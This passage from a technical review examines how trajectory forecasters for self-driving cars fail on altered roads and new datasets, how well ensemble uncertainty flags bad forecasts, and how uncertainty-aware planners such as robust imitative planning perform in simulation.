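Failures in these tests are more informative than successes. CoverNet's result of 0.241 on fast traffic is enough to show that its top probability can't serve as a general warning of unfamiliar scenes. ISAP succeeded on two gaps in the training data that the researchers chose, but roadworks or an unusual junction may differ from that data in other ways.

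## Tests on altered and generated scenes

When researchers withhold a city or road type from training, the test data usually differ from the training data in several ways. Researchers can isolate a single change by editing recorded scenes, for example by bending the road ahead of a vehicle or deleting some of its lanes, and running the same forecaster on the original and edited versions. It is harder to show that the edited scenes resemble ones a car would encounter.

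### Bending the road ahead

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, started from scenes in Argoverse 1 and shifted the map sideways in front of the target vehicle. If x is the distance ahead of the vehicle and y the distance to the side, each map point (x, y) moves to

(x, y + f(x − b))

Here b is 5 metres, and f is zero for negative numbers, so the road behind and immediately ahead of the vehicle keeps its shape. The three kinds of f produce a single turn, two opposite turns in a row, or a wavy "ripple" road.

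In one of the single turns, the road shifts sideways by f(s) = 0.002s³ metres over the first 10 metres of the turn, then continues straight in its new direction. At 25 metres ahead of the vehicle, it has shifted 8 metres, or about two lane widths.

To keep each bend drivable, they calculated the highest speed at which tyres would grip, √(μgR), where μ is the friction coefficient (0.7), g is gravitational acceleration and R is the bend's tightest radius. The single turn above has a tightest radius of about 13 metres, so the limit is about 34 km/h. If the recorded vehicle was faster, they lowered the speed in its past trajectory to the limit. They also ran a rule-based model that follows the centre of the lane and obeys the physics of steering, and it stayed on the road almost every time.

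For each scene, a search tried different bends and kept the one that put the most predicted points off the road. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which at least one predicted point was off the road.

| Forecaster | Original road | Single turn | Double turn | Ripple | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2 | 77 | 76 | 80 | 82 |
| WIMP | 1 | 46 | 50 | 58 | 63 |
| LaneGCN | 1 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 66 |
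| Rule-based | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LaneGCN's 66% is a worst-case figure, the share of scenes in which the search found at least one bend that sent the forecast off the road. With the gentlest bends, the share was 8%.

Bahari and colleagues then searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for real places that resembled the generated roads, and showed that LaneGCN's predictions left the road in some of them. These examples show that such failures can happen on real road shapes, but not how often they do. The search measured resemblance using LaneGCN's own map features, so feature collapse could have made different roads count as similar.

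Bahari and colleagues suspect the cause described earlier, that forecasters have little need for the map because past motion predicts most training samples so well. *Stay on Track* (Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues, 2023) found that the predicted paths hardly changed when the road bent. This is more direct evidence that forecasters neglect the map than the earlier studies of straight driving, because here the road changed while the past motion stayed the same or was only slowed.

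These failure rates may still overstate how often the models fail on real bends, because drivers usually brake before a sharp turn and a slowed copy of a straight-road history doesn't include that clue. Designers also can't simply remove the history, because LaneGCN's minADE on ordinary scenes rose from 0.65 to 0.98 metres when Hallgarten and colleagues did so.

These tests measure errors in the predicted path, not overconfidence. Bahari and colleagues checked only LaneGCN's most likely path, whatever its probability. For DATF and WIMP, which give no probabilities, they checked the predicted path closest to the true one.

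The tests suggest a problem for ensembles. On the generated roads where LaneGCN failed, WIMP's predictions also left the road in 61% of cases and DATF's in 82%. If the networks in an ensemble also share this error, disagreement between them won't reveal it.

### Retraining and tying forecasts to the road

Bahari and colleagues trained LaneGCN further on a mixture of original and generated scenes. Its worst-case off-road rate fell from 66% to 46%, and its average error on ordinary scenes stayed at 1.35 metres. They tested it on the same three types of bend, so the improvement may not extend to other road shapes.

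*A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Rahimi and Alahi, 2024) added training penalties for forecasts that leave the road, go against the traffic direction or show too little variety. It scored forecasts by how far the predicted points strayed beyond the drivable area. For the Wayformer forecaster on nuScenes, the score was 2.73 on original roads and 8.89 on bent ones. The penalties reduced the score on bent roads to 6.93.

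Rahimi and Alahi report an average reduction of 37% on bent roads across two forecasters and two datasets. That figure matches the average of the better result for each forecaster and dataset, using either the off-road penalty alone or all three penalties. With all three penalties in every case, the average reduction is 26%. In every case, the forecaster with penalties still did worse on bent roads than the one without them did on the original roads.

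Changing how the forecaster represents the road had a larger effect. Hallgarten and colleagues described each position by its distance along a lane and its offset from the lane's centre. A bent lane is straight in these coordinates, so a network that extends past motion will follow the bend. The new coordinates cut off-road forecasts on bent roads by more than 90%. On ordinary scenes, LaneGCN's minADE for six paths rose from 0.65 to 0.74 metres, although Hallgarten and colleagues say that average performance did not suffer. *Path Diffuser* (2025), a paper on generating traffic for simulators, also found that candidate paths aligned with the lanes helped on bent roads, where other models often produced straight lines.

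*Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) restricts the network's output directly. The software finds the left and right edges of the road for each permitted direction of travel. At each point along the road, the network outputs two weights that sum to one, and the path passes through the weighted average of the two edges, so the path must stay between them, apart from small errors from smoothing the edges.

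They compared the restricted version with the original forecaster, a transformer called HPTR, on 100 scenes from Argoverse 2. HPTR's off-road rate was 1.5% on the original roads and 66% on the bent ones, where the restricted version's rate was 1%. Bahari and colleagues had also found a rate of 66%, but their forecasts covered three seconds rather than six, so the match doesn't mean that forecasters had made no progress.

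The restriction made predictions less accurate on ordinary scenes, raising minADE from 0.88 to 0.95 metres and the miss rate from 26% to 30%. On left U-turns, which were absent from the training data, it reduced minADE from 7.42 to 3.11 metres. But both versions missed the true end position by more than 2 metres in every U-turn, so keeping trajectories on the road was not enough to predict where the driver would go.

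These methods correct one kind of error but do not estimate epistemic uncertainty. At an unfamiliar roundabout, Abouelazm and colleagues' forecaster could keep every predicted path on the road and still assign an unjustified 97% probability to one exit. The forecaster also depends on a correct map, because a path that stays between the mapped road edges may leave the real road if those edges are wrong.

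### Damaged histories and missing lanes

Distelzweig and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty on altered scenes, using nuScenes and three forecasters (LaPred, LAformer and PGP). They built every ensemble from three networks or three dropout passes, and the mixed ensemble contained one network of each design. They estimated total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with entropies, as described earlier, and calculated each one's correlation with minADE for five paths.

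On the original scenes, the results were as follows.

| Forecaster | minADE (m) | Correlation, total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed ensemble | 1.22 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Three LAformers | 1.20 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Three PGPs | 1.22 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Three LaPreds | 1.34 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| LAformer with dropout | 1.28 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| PGP with dropout | 1.26 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
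| LaPred with dropout | 1.39 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Single LAformer | 1.51 | 0.26 | 0.26 | – |
| Single PGP | 1.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | – |
| Single LaPred | 1.53 | 0.15 | 0.15 | – |

Distelzweig and colleagues attribute the ensembles' advantage to epistemic uncertainty, which single models leave out. The table only partly supports this. In the mixed ensemble, the aleatoric part alone had a correlation of 0.36, higher than any single model's, and adding the epistemic part raised it only to 0.38. Averaging may have improved the aleatoric estimate.

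The method of choosing paths also differed. For ensembles, the software chose five paths to minimise the expected error, and for single models it took the five most likely. This choice affects minADE, so it could account for some of the difference in correlation.

Robust imitative planning, a driving method, scores uncertainty by how much the networks' log-likelihoods vary. For every ensemble tested, this score correlated less strongly with error than the entropy-based epistemic score did, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.17.

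### How far a correlation of 0.38 helps

The mixed ensemble's total uncertainty has a correlation of 0.38 with error, so a straight-line fit explains about 14% (0.38²) of the variation in error. If uncertainty and error follow a joint Gaussian distribution with this correlation, then for two scenes picked at random, the one with the higher uncertainty has the larger error 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

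If a car flags the 100 most uncertain of 1,000 forecasts, about 26 of them will be among the 100 with the largest errors, compared with about 10 if it flagged forecasts at random. The other 74 or so are false alarms, so a planner that braked at every flag would usually brake without good reason. The car would also fail to flag about 74 of the 100 worst forecasts.

The score is more useful for decisions about many scenes together. In the same model, the average error of the flagged forecasts is about two thirds of a standard deviation above the overall average. A developer using the score to choose thousands of recordings for inspection would benefit, even though many individual choices would be wrong.

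The correlation is weak partly because of how error is measured. At a T-junction, a good forecaster has high total uncertainty but a low minADE, because it predicts a path down each branch. Even perfect probabilities would therefore not produce a correlation of 1.

### Uncertainty on the damaged scenes

Distelzweig and colleagues then ran the same tests on the damaged scenes described earlier, with reversed, shuffled or half-blank histories, three quarters of the lanes missing, or some combination of these changes. Prediction errors rose overall, but usually less for ensembles than for single models. The mixed ensemble was the most robust, with a smaller rise than each single model in every comparison.

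The correlation between total uncertainty and error fell under most alterations but rose under some. The mixed ensemble, which combined different designs, always had a higher correlation than the single models. Ensembles made by training one design three times improved on the single models less consistently. Dropout did better than separately trained networks for two of the three designs, the reverse of the order on the original scenes.

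Epistemic uncertainty separated altered scenes from original ones most clearly. For every alteration except the half-blank history, the median epistemic uncertainty was above the upper quartile for the original scenes. An alarm set at that quartile would flag more than half of those altered scenes and a quarter of the original ones. If the scores follow Gaussians with equal variance, the AUROC is at least 0.68. For the half-blank history, the median was above the original median but not the upper quartile, so the alarm would miss many of those scenes.

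Aleatoric uncertainty also rose, but it separated the scenes less clearly than epistemic uncertainty did. Damaged inputs are unlike the training data, so the networks' predictions for them differ, which raises epistemic uncertainty. On the original data, much of the error comes from unpredictable drivers, so aleatoric uncertainty predicts it better.

The paper reports these detection results only for the mixed ensemble, which had done best in the earlier tests. Simple checks could also catch some of the alterations, since a history full of zeros is easy to recognise and a shuffled track may contain impossible jumps between positions. So a high detection rate on such scenes would not prove that a car needs an ensemble to find them.

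In this design, the city, the traffic and the driver's actual path are the same before and after the change, so any consistent rise in uncertainty must come from the damage.

Deleting lanes from the map is more like a sensor failure than like driving in a new town. In a new town, the car may have a complete map and clean histories, and only the road layout or the drivers' habits are unfamiliar. Because of feature collapse, networks that disagree about a map with missing lanes might still agree about an unfamiliar but clearly drawn roundabout.

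The scenes with bent roads are more like a new town because their maps are intact, but the studies that used them didn't measure epistemic uncertainty. Running the mixed ensemble on these scenes would show whether its networks disagree when their forecasts leave the road, or all predict a straight path with high confidence.

### Uncertainty in maps built while driving

If the likely problem is a sensor failure, the software that builds the map can report it directly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study cars that build a map from camera images as they drive. The map network has two output heads, one of which uses features from an earlier layer. Each head predicts the position and class of every map element, with classes such as road boundary, lane divider and pedestrian crossing.

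The two heads' disagreement about position gives a positional uncertainty, and their disagreement about class gives a semantic uncertainty. The semantic uncertainty is (c − c′)², where c and c′ are the probabilities the two heads assign to a class, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.16. The forecaster receives both uncertainties as inputs along with the map.

Sun and colleagues describe both map uncertainties as epistemic, but these uncertainties concern the parameters of the network that builds the map. The forecasters, HiVT and DenseTNT, each still use one set of weights and do not estimate their own epistemic uncertainty.

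The method's derivation also assumes that the two heads' parameters are independent draws from one distribution, but the heads share most of an image encoder and receive features from different layers. Their predictions can therefore differ because of the heads' design, or contain the same error because of the shared encoder.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on ordinary nuScenes scenes with four map builders and compared it with an earlier method by Gu and colleagues that also gives map uncertainty to the forecaster. HiVT improved on all three accuracy measures with every map builder. In the best case, its miss rate was 8.5% without map uncertainty, 7.3% with the earlier method and 5.7% with the new one.

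DenseTNT's results were mixed. With one map builder, its miss rate was 41.4% without map uncertainty, 39.1% with the earlier method and 42.3% with the new one. With another, adding only positional uncertainty raised the miss rate from 35.4% to 42.9%. Even where accuracy improved, the second head may have helped by improving the map, since the forecaster receives the average of the two heads' class probabilities.

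In Sun and colleagues' examples, map uncertainty was high at junctions hidden by buildings or vehicles, and in rain and darkness. They also show a failure on a clear, straight road. The forecast continued straight, but the driver drifted left, which map uncertainty could not have predicted.

A car may need separate uncertainty estimates for the map and the forecaster. If a parked lorry hides half of a familiar junction, map uncertainty should be high, even though the forecaster was trained on many such junctions. If a roundabout is in full view but the forecaster's training logs contained none, the map may be accurate and its uncertainty low, but the forecaster's epistemic uncertainty should be high.

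## Tests across datasets and cities

Testing a forecaster in a new city changes the road layouts, driving habits and perhaps the weather all at once, whereas editing a recorded scene changes one thing at a time. If the test data also comes from another company's cars, the sensors, labels and map format change too. These tests are closer to what happens when a self-driving service expands, but they make it harder to find the cause of an error.

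### One fleet in several cities

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) includes 600,000 ten-second driving scenes from six places, all recorded by Yandex's self-driving fleet and tracked with the same perception software. The forecaster uses five seconds of history to predict the next five. It is trained only on dry-weather scenes from Moscow, and the shifted test scenes come from Ann Arbor (6,617) and Tel Aviv (3,322), in all weather conditions.

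The standard split can't separate the effect of weather from that of the city, because every shifted scene comes from a new city. It leaves out about 3,700 test scenes from Moscow in rain, sleet or snow, which a researcher could use to test the effect of weather alone. Dry scenes from Ann Arbor would test the effect of the city. Snow may degrade the sensor readings, so the effect of weather can include the effect of poorer tracks.

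Malinin and colleagues argue that a forecaster's uncertainty should rise with the likely size of its error, whether or not a scene counts as shifted. A forecaster may do well on an ordinary street in Tel Aviv and badly at a rare junction in Moscow. They therefore evaluate accuracy and uncertainty together, using a retention curve.

### A retention curve in numbers

To draw the curve, a researcher sorts the forecasts from most to least uncertain and replaces them with the true path, one at a time. A replaced forecast counts as an error of zero and stays in the average, as if the car had asked a human who always knew the answer. (In another version, the researcher drops the uncertain forecasts and averages only the rest.)

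Suppose four forecasts have errors of 4, 2, 1 and 1 metres. The table gives the average error in metres after each replacement. In the middle column, the uncertainty score wrongly ranks the 2-metre error above the 4-metre one.

| Forecasts replaced | Perfect order | Top two swapped | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
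| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

A lower area is better. Malinin and colleagues want the measure to reward accuracy as well as good uncertainty, so halving all four errors would halve the area even if the order stayed the same. Dividing the area by the initial average error gives a rough measure of the order alone. This ratio is 0.5 for a random order and 0.34 for the perfect order in this example.

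### Ensembles on Shifts

Malinin and colleagues used robust imitative planning, the driving method mentioned earlier, to turn one, three or five networks into a forecaster. With five networks, it works as follows:

1. Each network generates ten paths.
2. Every network scores all 50 paths by their log-likelihood, and the software averages the five scores for each path.
3. The forecaster keeps the five paths with the highest averages.
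4. The uncertainty of the forecast is the mean of those five averages, with the sign reversed.

They tried two network designs. The table gives the results for the simpler one, a recurrent network that learns to imitate recorded paths.

| | One network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|
| minADE, Moscow (m) | 0.829 | 0.777 |
| minADE, shifted scenes (m) | 1.084 | 1.014 |
| Average error weighted by path probability, all scenes (m) | 1.164 | 1.082 |
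| Area under the retention curve | 0.293 | 0.258 |
| Area divided by average error | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| AUROC for shifted scenes | 0.528 | 0.521 |

The ensemble was about 6% more accurate than a single network, both in Moscow and on the shifted scenes. For both, minADE was 31% higher on the shifted scenes than in Moscow. The ensemble reduced the area under the retention curve by 12%. More than half of that reduction came from smaller errors, and the rest came from ranking the scenes slightly better by uncertainty.

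The uncertainty score could barely distinguish the new cities from Moscow, but ranking forecasts by the score was much better than ranking them at random for finding bad ones. A planner could use the score to treat individual forecasts with more caution, but not to recognise that the car was in a new city.

Malinin and colleagues suggest that the detection result may reflect high aleatoric uncertainty in all the scenes. This is plausible because Yandex favoured scenes in which its own forecaster had made mistakes when it chose the data, so the Moscow data contain more difficult traffic than an ordinary drive would.

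The score also doesn't measure disagreement between networks, so the uncertainty is high if all five agree in giving low likelihoods to every path at a busy junction. To account for disagreement, Malinin and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores from their mean. On the development set, which uses other new places, this version had an AUROC of 0.473, slightly worse than guessing. They did not test mutual information, which separated altered scenes from original ones in the experiments described earlier.

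### Transfers between large datasets

Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, converted several datasets to one format and trained three forecasters on each. They scored them with brier-minFDE:

brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the path closest to the true one. The table gives the results for MTR, the largest of the three forecasters, and lower values are better.

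| Training data | Cases | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Models always scored worse when trained on a different dataset from the one they were tested on. For the largest gaps, the difference must come mostly from distance, since the score's probability term can't exceed 1. For example, MTR scored 5.25 worse on Waymo when trained on nuScenes than when trained on Waymo.

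Waymo's data transferred best, partly because of its size, but variety seems to matter too. Feng and colleagues repeated the test with 30,000 cases from each dataset, using a smaller forecaster called AutoBot, and the datasets ranked in the same order. Waymo has about twice the proportion of left and right turns as the other two.

AutoBot predicted better after training on a small amount of local data than after training on a large amount from elsewhere. On Argoverse 2, it scored 2.90 (lower is better) after training on 30,000 local cases and 3.23 after 1.8 million cases from Waymo. On nuScenes, the corresponding scores were 3.38 and 3.73. The local cases had the advantage of coming from the same roads and the same recording process as the test cases.

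### New roads or new recordings

The original datasets differ in ways unrelated to driving. The length of the recorded history varies, and map points are about 1 metre apart in nuScenes but half a metre apart in Waymo. Feng and colleagues gave every forecaster two seconds of history and interpolated the maps to half-metre spacing, but interpolation can't restore the shape of a bend if the original map points were too far apart.

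Differences in tracking are harder to remove. Suppose one dataset locates a vehicle to within 1 centimetre and another to within 10 centimetres, both ten times a second. A speed calculated from two successive positions is then typically wrong by 0.14 metres per second in the first dataset and 1.4 in the second. If a network has learned from the first dataset to rely on this speed, the error in the second would put its six-second forecast off by about 8 metres. The network could make this error with high confidence, even on roads well represented in its training data.

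Feng and colleagues therefore ran a test within nuPlan, training AutoBot on 10,000 cases from one city at a time. The table again gives brier-minFDE.

| Training city | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

On average, training in another city made the score 1.45 worse than training locally. In the equal-sized test across datasets, the same forecaster's score worsened by an average of 1.76. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the cities and the number of training cases differ, but they suggest that new roads and habits could account for much of the loss between datasets.

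Feng and colleagues attribute the poor average performance of the model trained in Singapore to people driving on the left there. That can't be the only important difference between the cities, because the model trained in Boston lost more performance in Pittsburgh, where people drive on the right as they do in Boston, than in Singapore.

To test how a forecaster handles a new dataset from the same city, researchers could train it on nuPlan's Boston data and test it on the Boston scenes in nuScenes. To vary the traffic while keeping the road fixed, they could use the INT2 dataset, which records the same intersections during and outside rush hour (Yan, 2023, *INT2 Interactive Trajectory Prediction at Intersections*).

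### Bayesian parameters and uncertainty estimates across datasets

GNeVA, the forecaster with a distribution over its component parameters, lost accuracy when transferred between Argoverse 1 and INTERACTION. The table gives minADE and minFDE in metres.

| Training data | Tested on Argoverse 1 | Tested on INTERACTION |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | 0.78 / 1.06 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
| INTERACTION | 0.92 / 1.34 | 0.25 / 0.64 |

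Lu and colleagues conclude that the model trained on INTERACTION transferred worse, as they expected because its data is less varied. On Argoverse 1, training on INTERACTION instead of Argoverse 1 raised minADE by 0.14 metres (18%). On INTERACTION, training on Argoverse 1 instead raised it by 0.12 metres (48%). The model trained on INTERACTION therefore transferred slightly worse in metres but better in percentages, so the test gives little evidence about which dataset better prepares a model for the other.

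This test, like GNeVA's tests on held-out road types, included no point-estimate network for comparison and didn't measure calibration, so it can't show whether the posterior helped. Lu and colleagues note that the datasets differ in sensor noise as well as in traffic.

Gilles, Sabatini and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation for Cross-dataset performance in Trajectory prediction*, tested two forecasters across Argoverse, nuScenes, INTERACTION and Shifts. They proposed a new uncertainty estimate and report that a forecaster can use it to perform better on other datasets. In principle, a forecaster could do this by spreading its candidate paths more widely when uncertain, so that one of them is more likely to be close to the true path. That would improve accuracy, but it wouldn't show that the stated probabilities match how often each path occurs. Feng and colleagues object that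 the study gives limited insight into why performance differs between datasets.

### The case for more data and better models

More training data is an obvious remedy for errors caused by a lack of knowledge. Pooling the three datasets improved MTR's score on nuScenes by 21%, from 2.86 to 2.27, and put it first among public methods on the nuScenes leaderboard at the time. Pooling did not change the network's design or slow its forecasts. The ensemble on Shifts reduced errors by about 6% but required running five networks. The measures and datasets differ, but pooling looks like the better use of effort for reducing error.

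The gains were largest for some of the hard-to-forecast manoeuvres. On nuScenes, pooling reduced MTR's brier-minFDE from 4.85 to 2.82 for left turns and from 8.13 to 2.98 for U-turns to the right. A planner that receives a good forecast of a U-turn can drive normally instead of slowing down or leaving more room, as it would have to if it received only a warning.

Larger models also seem to benefit more from extra data. Pooling datasets improved the nuScenes score by 9% for AutoBot, which has 1.5 million weights, and by 21% for MTR, which has 60 million. Wayformer, which has 16.5 million, improved by 24%, so size isn't the only factor.

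A better representation can help without more data, as the lane-based coordinates did on bent roads. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) compared how well three forecasters transferred between Argoverse 2 and Waymo. The smallest, which had the strongest built-in assumptions, generalised best in both directions. This supports focusing on better design rather than uncertainty estimates, and counts against relying on model size. All three transferred poorly from the larger Waymo dataset to Argoverse 2, so a large training set didn't solve the problem either.

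In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) measured how similar 24 datasets were to each other and found that similarity correlated strongly with how well forecasters transferred between them. A company could use such a score to choose which existing logs to train on for a new city, although it would first need some recordings from that city.

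Together, these results are strong evidence against treating uncertainty estimates as the main remedy. If a fleet has logged thousands of roundabouts, an ordinary network can learn how drivers behave at them, and a posterior over the weights should add little.

### The roads and errors that remain

Feng and colleagues tested on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo, which were all in the pooled training data, so the pooled results don't show how a forecaster performs on a new dataset. Training on two of them and testing on the third would better test whether varied training data prepares a forecaster for roads it has never seen. Malinin and colleagues, like Itkina and Kochenderfer, believe that no training set can cover every situation, which is why they give robustness and uncertainty equal importance.

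Pooling datasets also brought little improvement on the hardest cases. Feng and colleagues grouped the nuScenes test cases by difficulty, measured as the distance between the true end position and a simple extrapolation of past motion.

| Error of simple extrapolation | MTR trained on nuScenes | MTR trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 m | 2.73 | 2.23 |
| 30 to 50 m | 4.52 | 2.97 |
| 50 to 100 m | 4.25 | 4.20 |

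Feng and colleagues link the large gain in the middle group to the many similar cases in the pooled data, so predictions for the hardest cases may also improve once the logs contain more of them. These cases are rare, so they take longer to collect, and the planner still has to respond to them in the meantime.

A lower average error also doesn't identify which forecasts are wrong. Suppose a forecaster is badly wrong in 100 of 1,000 scenes, and better training data reduces that to 50. If it gives its chosen path a probability of 97% in every scene, it is now better calibrated, because it is right 95% of the time instead of 90%. But because the probability is the same in every scene, a planner can't use it to tell which 50 forecasts to distrust.

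*UniTraj* doesn't measure whether more data makes the probabilities more reliable. Its general measures are minADE, minFDE, miss rate and brier-minFDE, none of which is a calibration error. The probability term in brier-minFDE penalises overconfidence, but only slightly. If a forecaster predicts both branches of a T-junction accurately and drivers split evenly, probabilities of 50/50 give an average penalty of 0.25, and 99/1 gives 0.49. That difference adds as much to the score as 24 centimetres of distance error, so a small gain in accuracy could hide a large loss of calibration. *RetroMotion* (2025) trained a forecaster on Waymo and tested it on Argoverse 2 and a third dataset. It followed the same protocol and also used distance measures and brier-minFDE.

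Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on between 20% and 100% of the pooled cases, and its average brier-minFDE fell steadily as the amount of data increased. Researchers could repeat that experiment with one city left out of every training set, and report brier-minFDE, calibration error and a retention curve for that city at each size. If extra data from elsewhere improved all three measures, uncertainty estimates would be less necessary there. If accuracy improved but the model's confidence still failed to identify the bad forecasts, a planner would still need a separate warning about them.

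## Driving tests in simulation and experience on public roads

Researchers use closed-loop simulation, in which the planner's decisions affect what happens next, to test whether its response to an uncertain forecast makes the car safer. Recorded data can't show this because the other drivers in a recording don't react to the car.

### Choosing a path with no bad score

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built a planner called robust imitative planning (RIP), which learns from recordings of an expert driver. It works in these steps:

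1. Several networks train separately, each on its own random resample of the recordings.
2. In a new scene x, network k gives any candidate path y for the car a log-likelihood, log qₖ(y | x). A high score means that an expert would be likely to drive that path.
3. The planner combines the networks' scores for each path, using either the lowest score or the average.
4. It adds a term that rewards paths ending near the car's goal.
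5. It adjusts the path step by step to maximise the total.

With the lowest score, the planner chooses the path y that maximises

minₖ log qₖ(y | x) + log p(goal | y)

Suppose three networks score three paths at the entrance to a roundabout, all equally good for reaching the goal.

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the central island | −1 | −9 | −8 | −6.0 | −9 |
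| Into the outer kerb | −8 | −1 | −9 | −6.0 | −9 |
| Around the island | −3 | −3 | −2 | −2.7 | −3 |

A planner with only network 1 would drive across the island, while both versions of RIP go around it.

The average version differs from the Bayesian average described earlier, although Filos and colleagues derive it from Bayesian decision theory. It averages the logarithms of the likelihoods, so one very low likelihood counts heavily against a path. Averaging the likelihoods directly would give 0.12 for the path across the island and 0.08 for the path around it, so the car would hit the island.

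### Results on CARNOVEL

Filos and colleagues created CARNOVEL, a benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator, to test RIP on unfamiliar roads. The networks learn from CARLA's autopilot in one town, then drive elsewhere on 27 tasks: seven with abnormal turns, eleven in a busy town, four on hills and five at roundabouts. A run succeeds if the car reaches its destination without a collision or traffic violation.

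The main baseline is a planner with one network of the same kind. Another baseline uses RIP's ensemble but takes the highest score for each path. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Planner | Abnormal turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74 ± 11 | 47 ± 15 | 70 ± 11 | 20 ± 9 |
| Ensemble, highest score | 69 ± 9 | 51 ± 21 | 75 ± 0 | 6 ± 10 |
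| RIP, average score | 84 ± 14 | 65 ± 23 | 98 ± 8 | 38 ± 6 |
| RIP, lowest score | 87 ± 14 | 63 ± 5 | 88 ± 13 | 42 ± 6 |

Both versions of RIP succeeded more often than the single network on every type of task. The highest-score planner used the same networks as RIP but did worse than the single network at roundabouts, so RIP's gain came from its caution, not just from having more networks.

The infraction rates are less consistent.

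| Infractions per kilometre | Abnormal turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.6 ± 4.1 | 8.5 ± 5.2 | 6.9 ± 4.1 | 6.2 ± 4.7 |
| RIP, average score | 7.9 ± 5.7 | 5.9 ± 4.0 | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 5.5 ± 5.6 |
| RIP, lowest score | 4.9 ± 3.6 | 3.2 ± 2.0 | 1.8 ± 1.7 | 4.3 ± 1.9 |

On abnormal turns, the average version had more infractions per kilometre than the single network. The paper's table heading implies rates a thousand times lower, but its text gives them per kilometre. The text's unit fits the failure rates better, since the single network failed about a quarter of its runs on abnormal turns, and those runs averaged only about 108 metres.

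Filos and colleagues label the ± figures as standard errors, but those for success match standard deviations across ten rounds of the tasks. For example, the lowest-score planner's 42 ± 6.32 at roundabouts is the mean and standard deviation from completing two of the five tasks in nine rounds and three in the tenth. The true standard errors would then be about a third as large, and chance differences between rounds could not explain the 22-point gap between this planner and the single network.

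The test used only five roundabouts. The single network completed one of them in most rounds and the lowest-score planner completed two, so a different set of five could give a different gap between them. The lowest-score planner still failed 58% of its roundabout runs.

These failures would not have shown up on an easier benchmark. Filos and colleagues report that the single-network planner, trained in one town and tested in another, succeeded in almost 100% of runs on CARLA's standard challenge. Another system, which received the simulator's exact state instead of sensor data, slightly outperformed RIP in the busy town but failed every roundabout run.

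### Asking an expert

RIP always chooses a path, even if every candidate has a low score from at least one network. An adaptive version, AdaRIP, can hand over control instead. It measures disagreement about the chosen path by the variance of the networks' scores:

u(y) = Varₖ [log qₖ(y | x)]

In the roundabout example, u is 12.7 for the path across the island and 0.2 for the path around it. If u exceeds a threshold, AdaRIP requests a path from an expert, follows it and uses it to update the networks. In the experiments, the expert was CARLA's autopilot.

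AdaRIP's success rate rose with the number of expert demonstrations on the tasks where RIP had done worst. Much of that improvement must come from the new training data, as it would for any forecaster given its first recordings of roundabouts. AdaRIP uses the variance only to decide when to collect demonstrations. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP may need many demonstrations and may lose earlier skills as it learns new ones.

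They also tested whether the variance could predict a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and recorded the uncertainty four seconds beforehand. RIP's variance was a useful warning, but the single network's likelihood was not. Four seconds might be enough for a human driver to take over, but a robotaxi has no driver on board, so it would need remote help or a safe place to stop.

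### From the car's own path to other people's

RIP is only indirectly relevant to trajectory forecasting because its networks score the car's own path. The car can avoid a low-scoring path, but it can't choose the path of an oncoming van. A comparable method for forecasts would test each of the car's plans against every network's forecast of the van, then choose the plan with the lowest worst-case risk. CARNOVEL did not test such a method. Some of its tasks are hard mainly because of the shape of the road, so RIP could improve results on those tasks without handling other traffic any better.

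RIP's variance also predicts forecast errors poorly. On ordinary nuScenes scenes, its correlation with error was only 0.04 to 0.17, as noted earlier. On altered scenes, Distelzweig and colleagues found that their own epistemic score correlated better with error than RIP's variance did in 41 of 42 combinations of ensemble and alteration. These results are evidence against using the variance to decide when to call an expert. They are weaker evidence against RIP's choice of path, which uses the lowest or average score, not the variance.

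### Closed-loop studies from 2025 and 2026

Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen (2025), in *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI*, tested a planner that does use forecasts of other road users. The forecasts come from MTR, and the planner relies on them less when recent ones have been wrong. It calculates the risk of each plan as

ω × risk with MTR's forecasts + (1 − ω) × risk with simple forecasts

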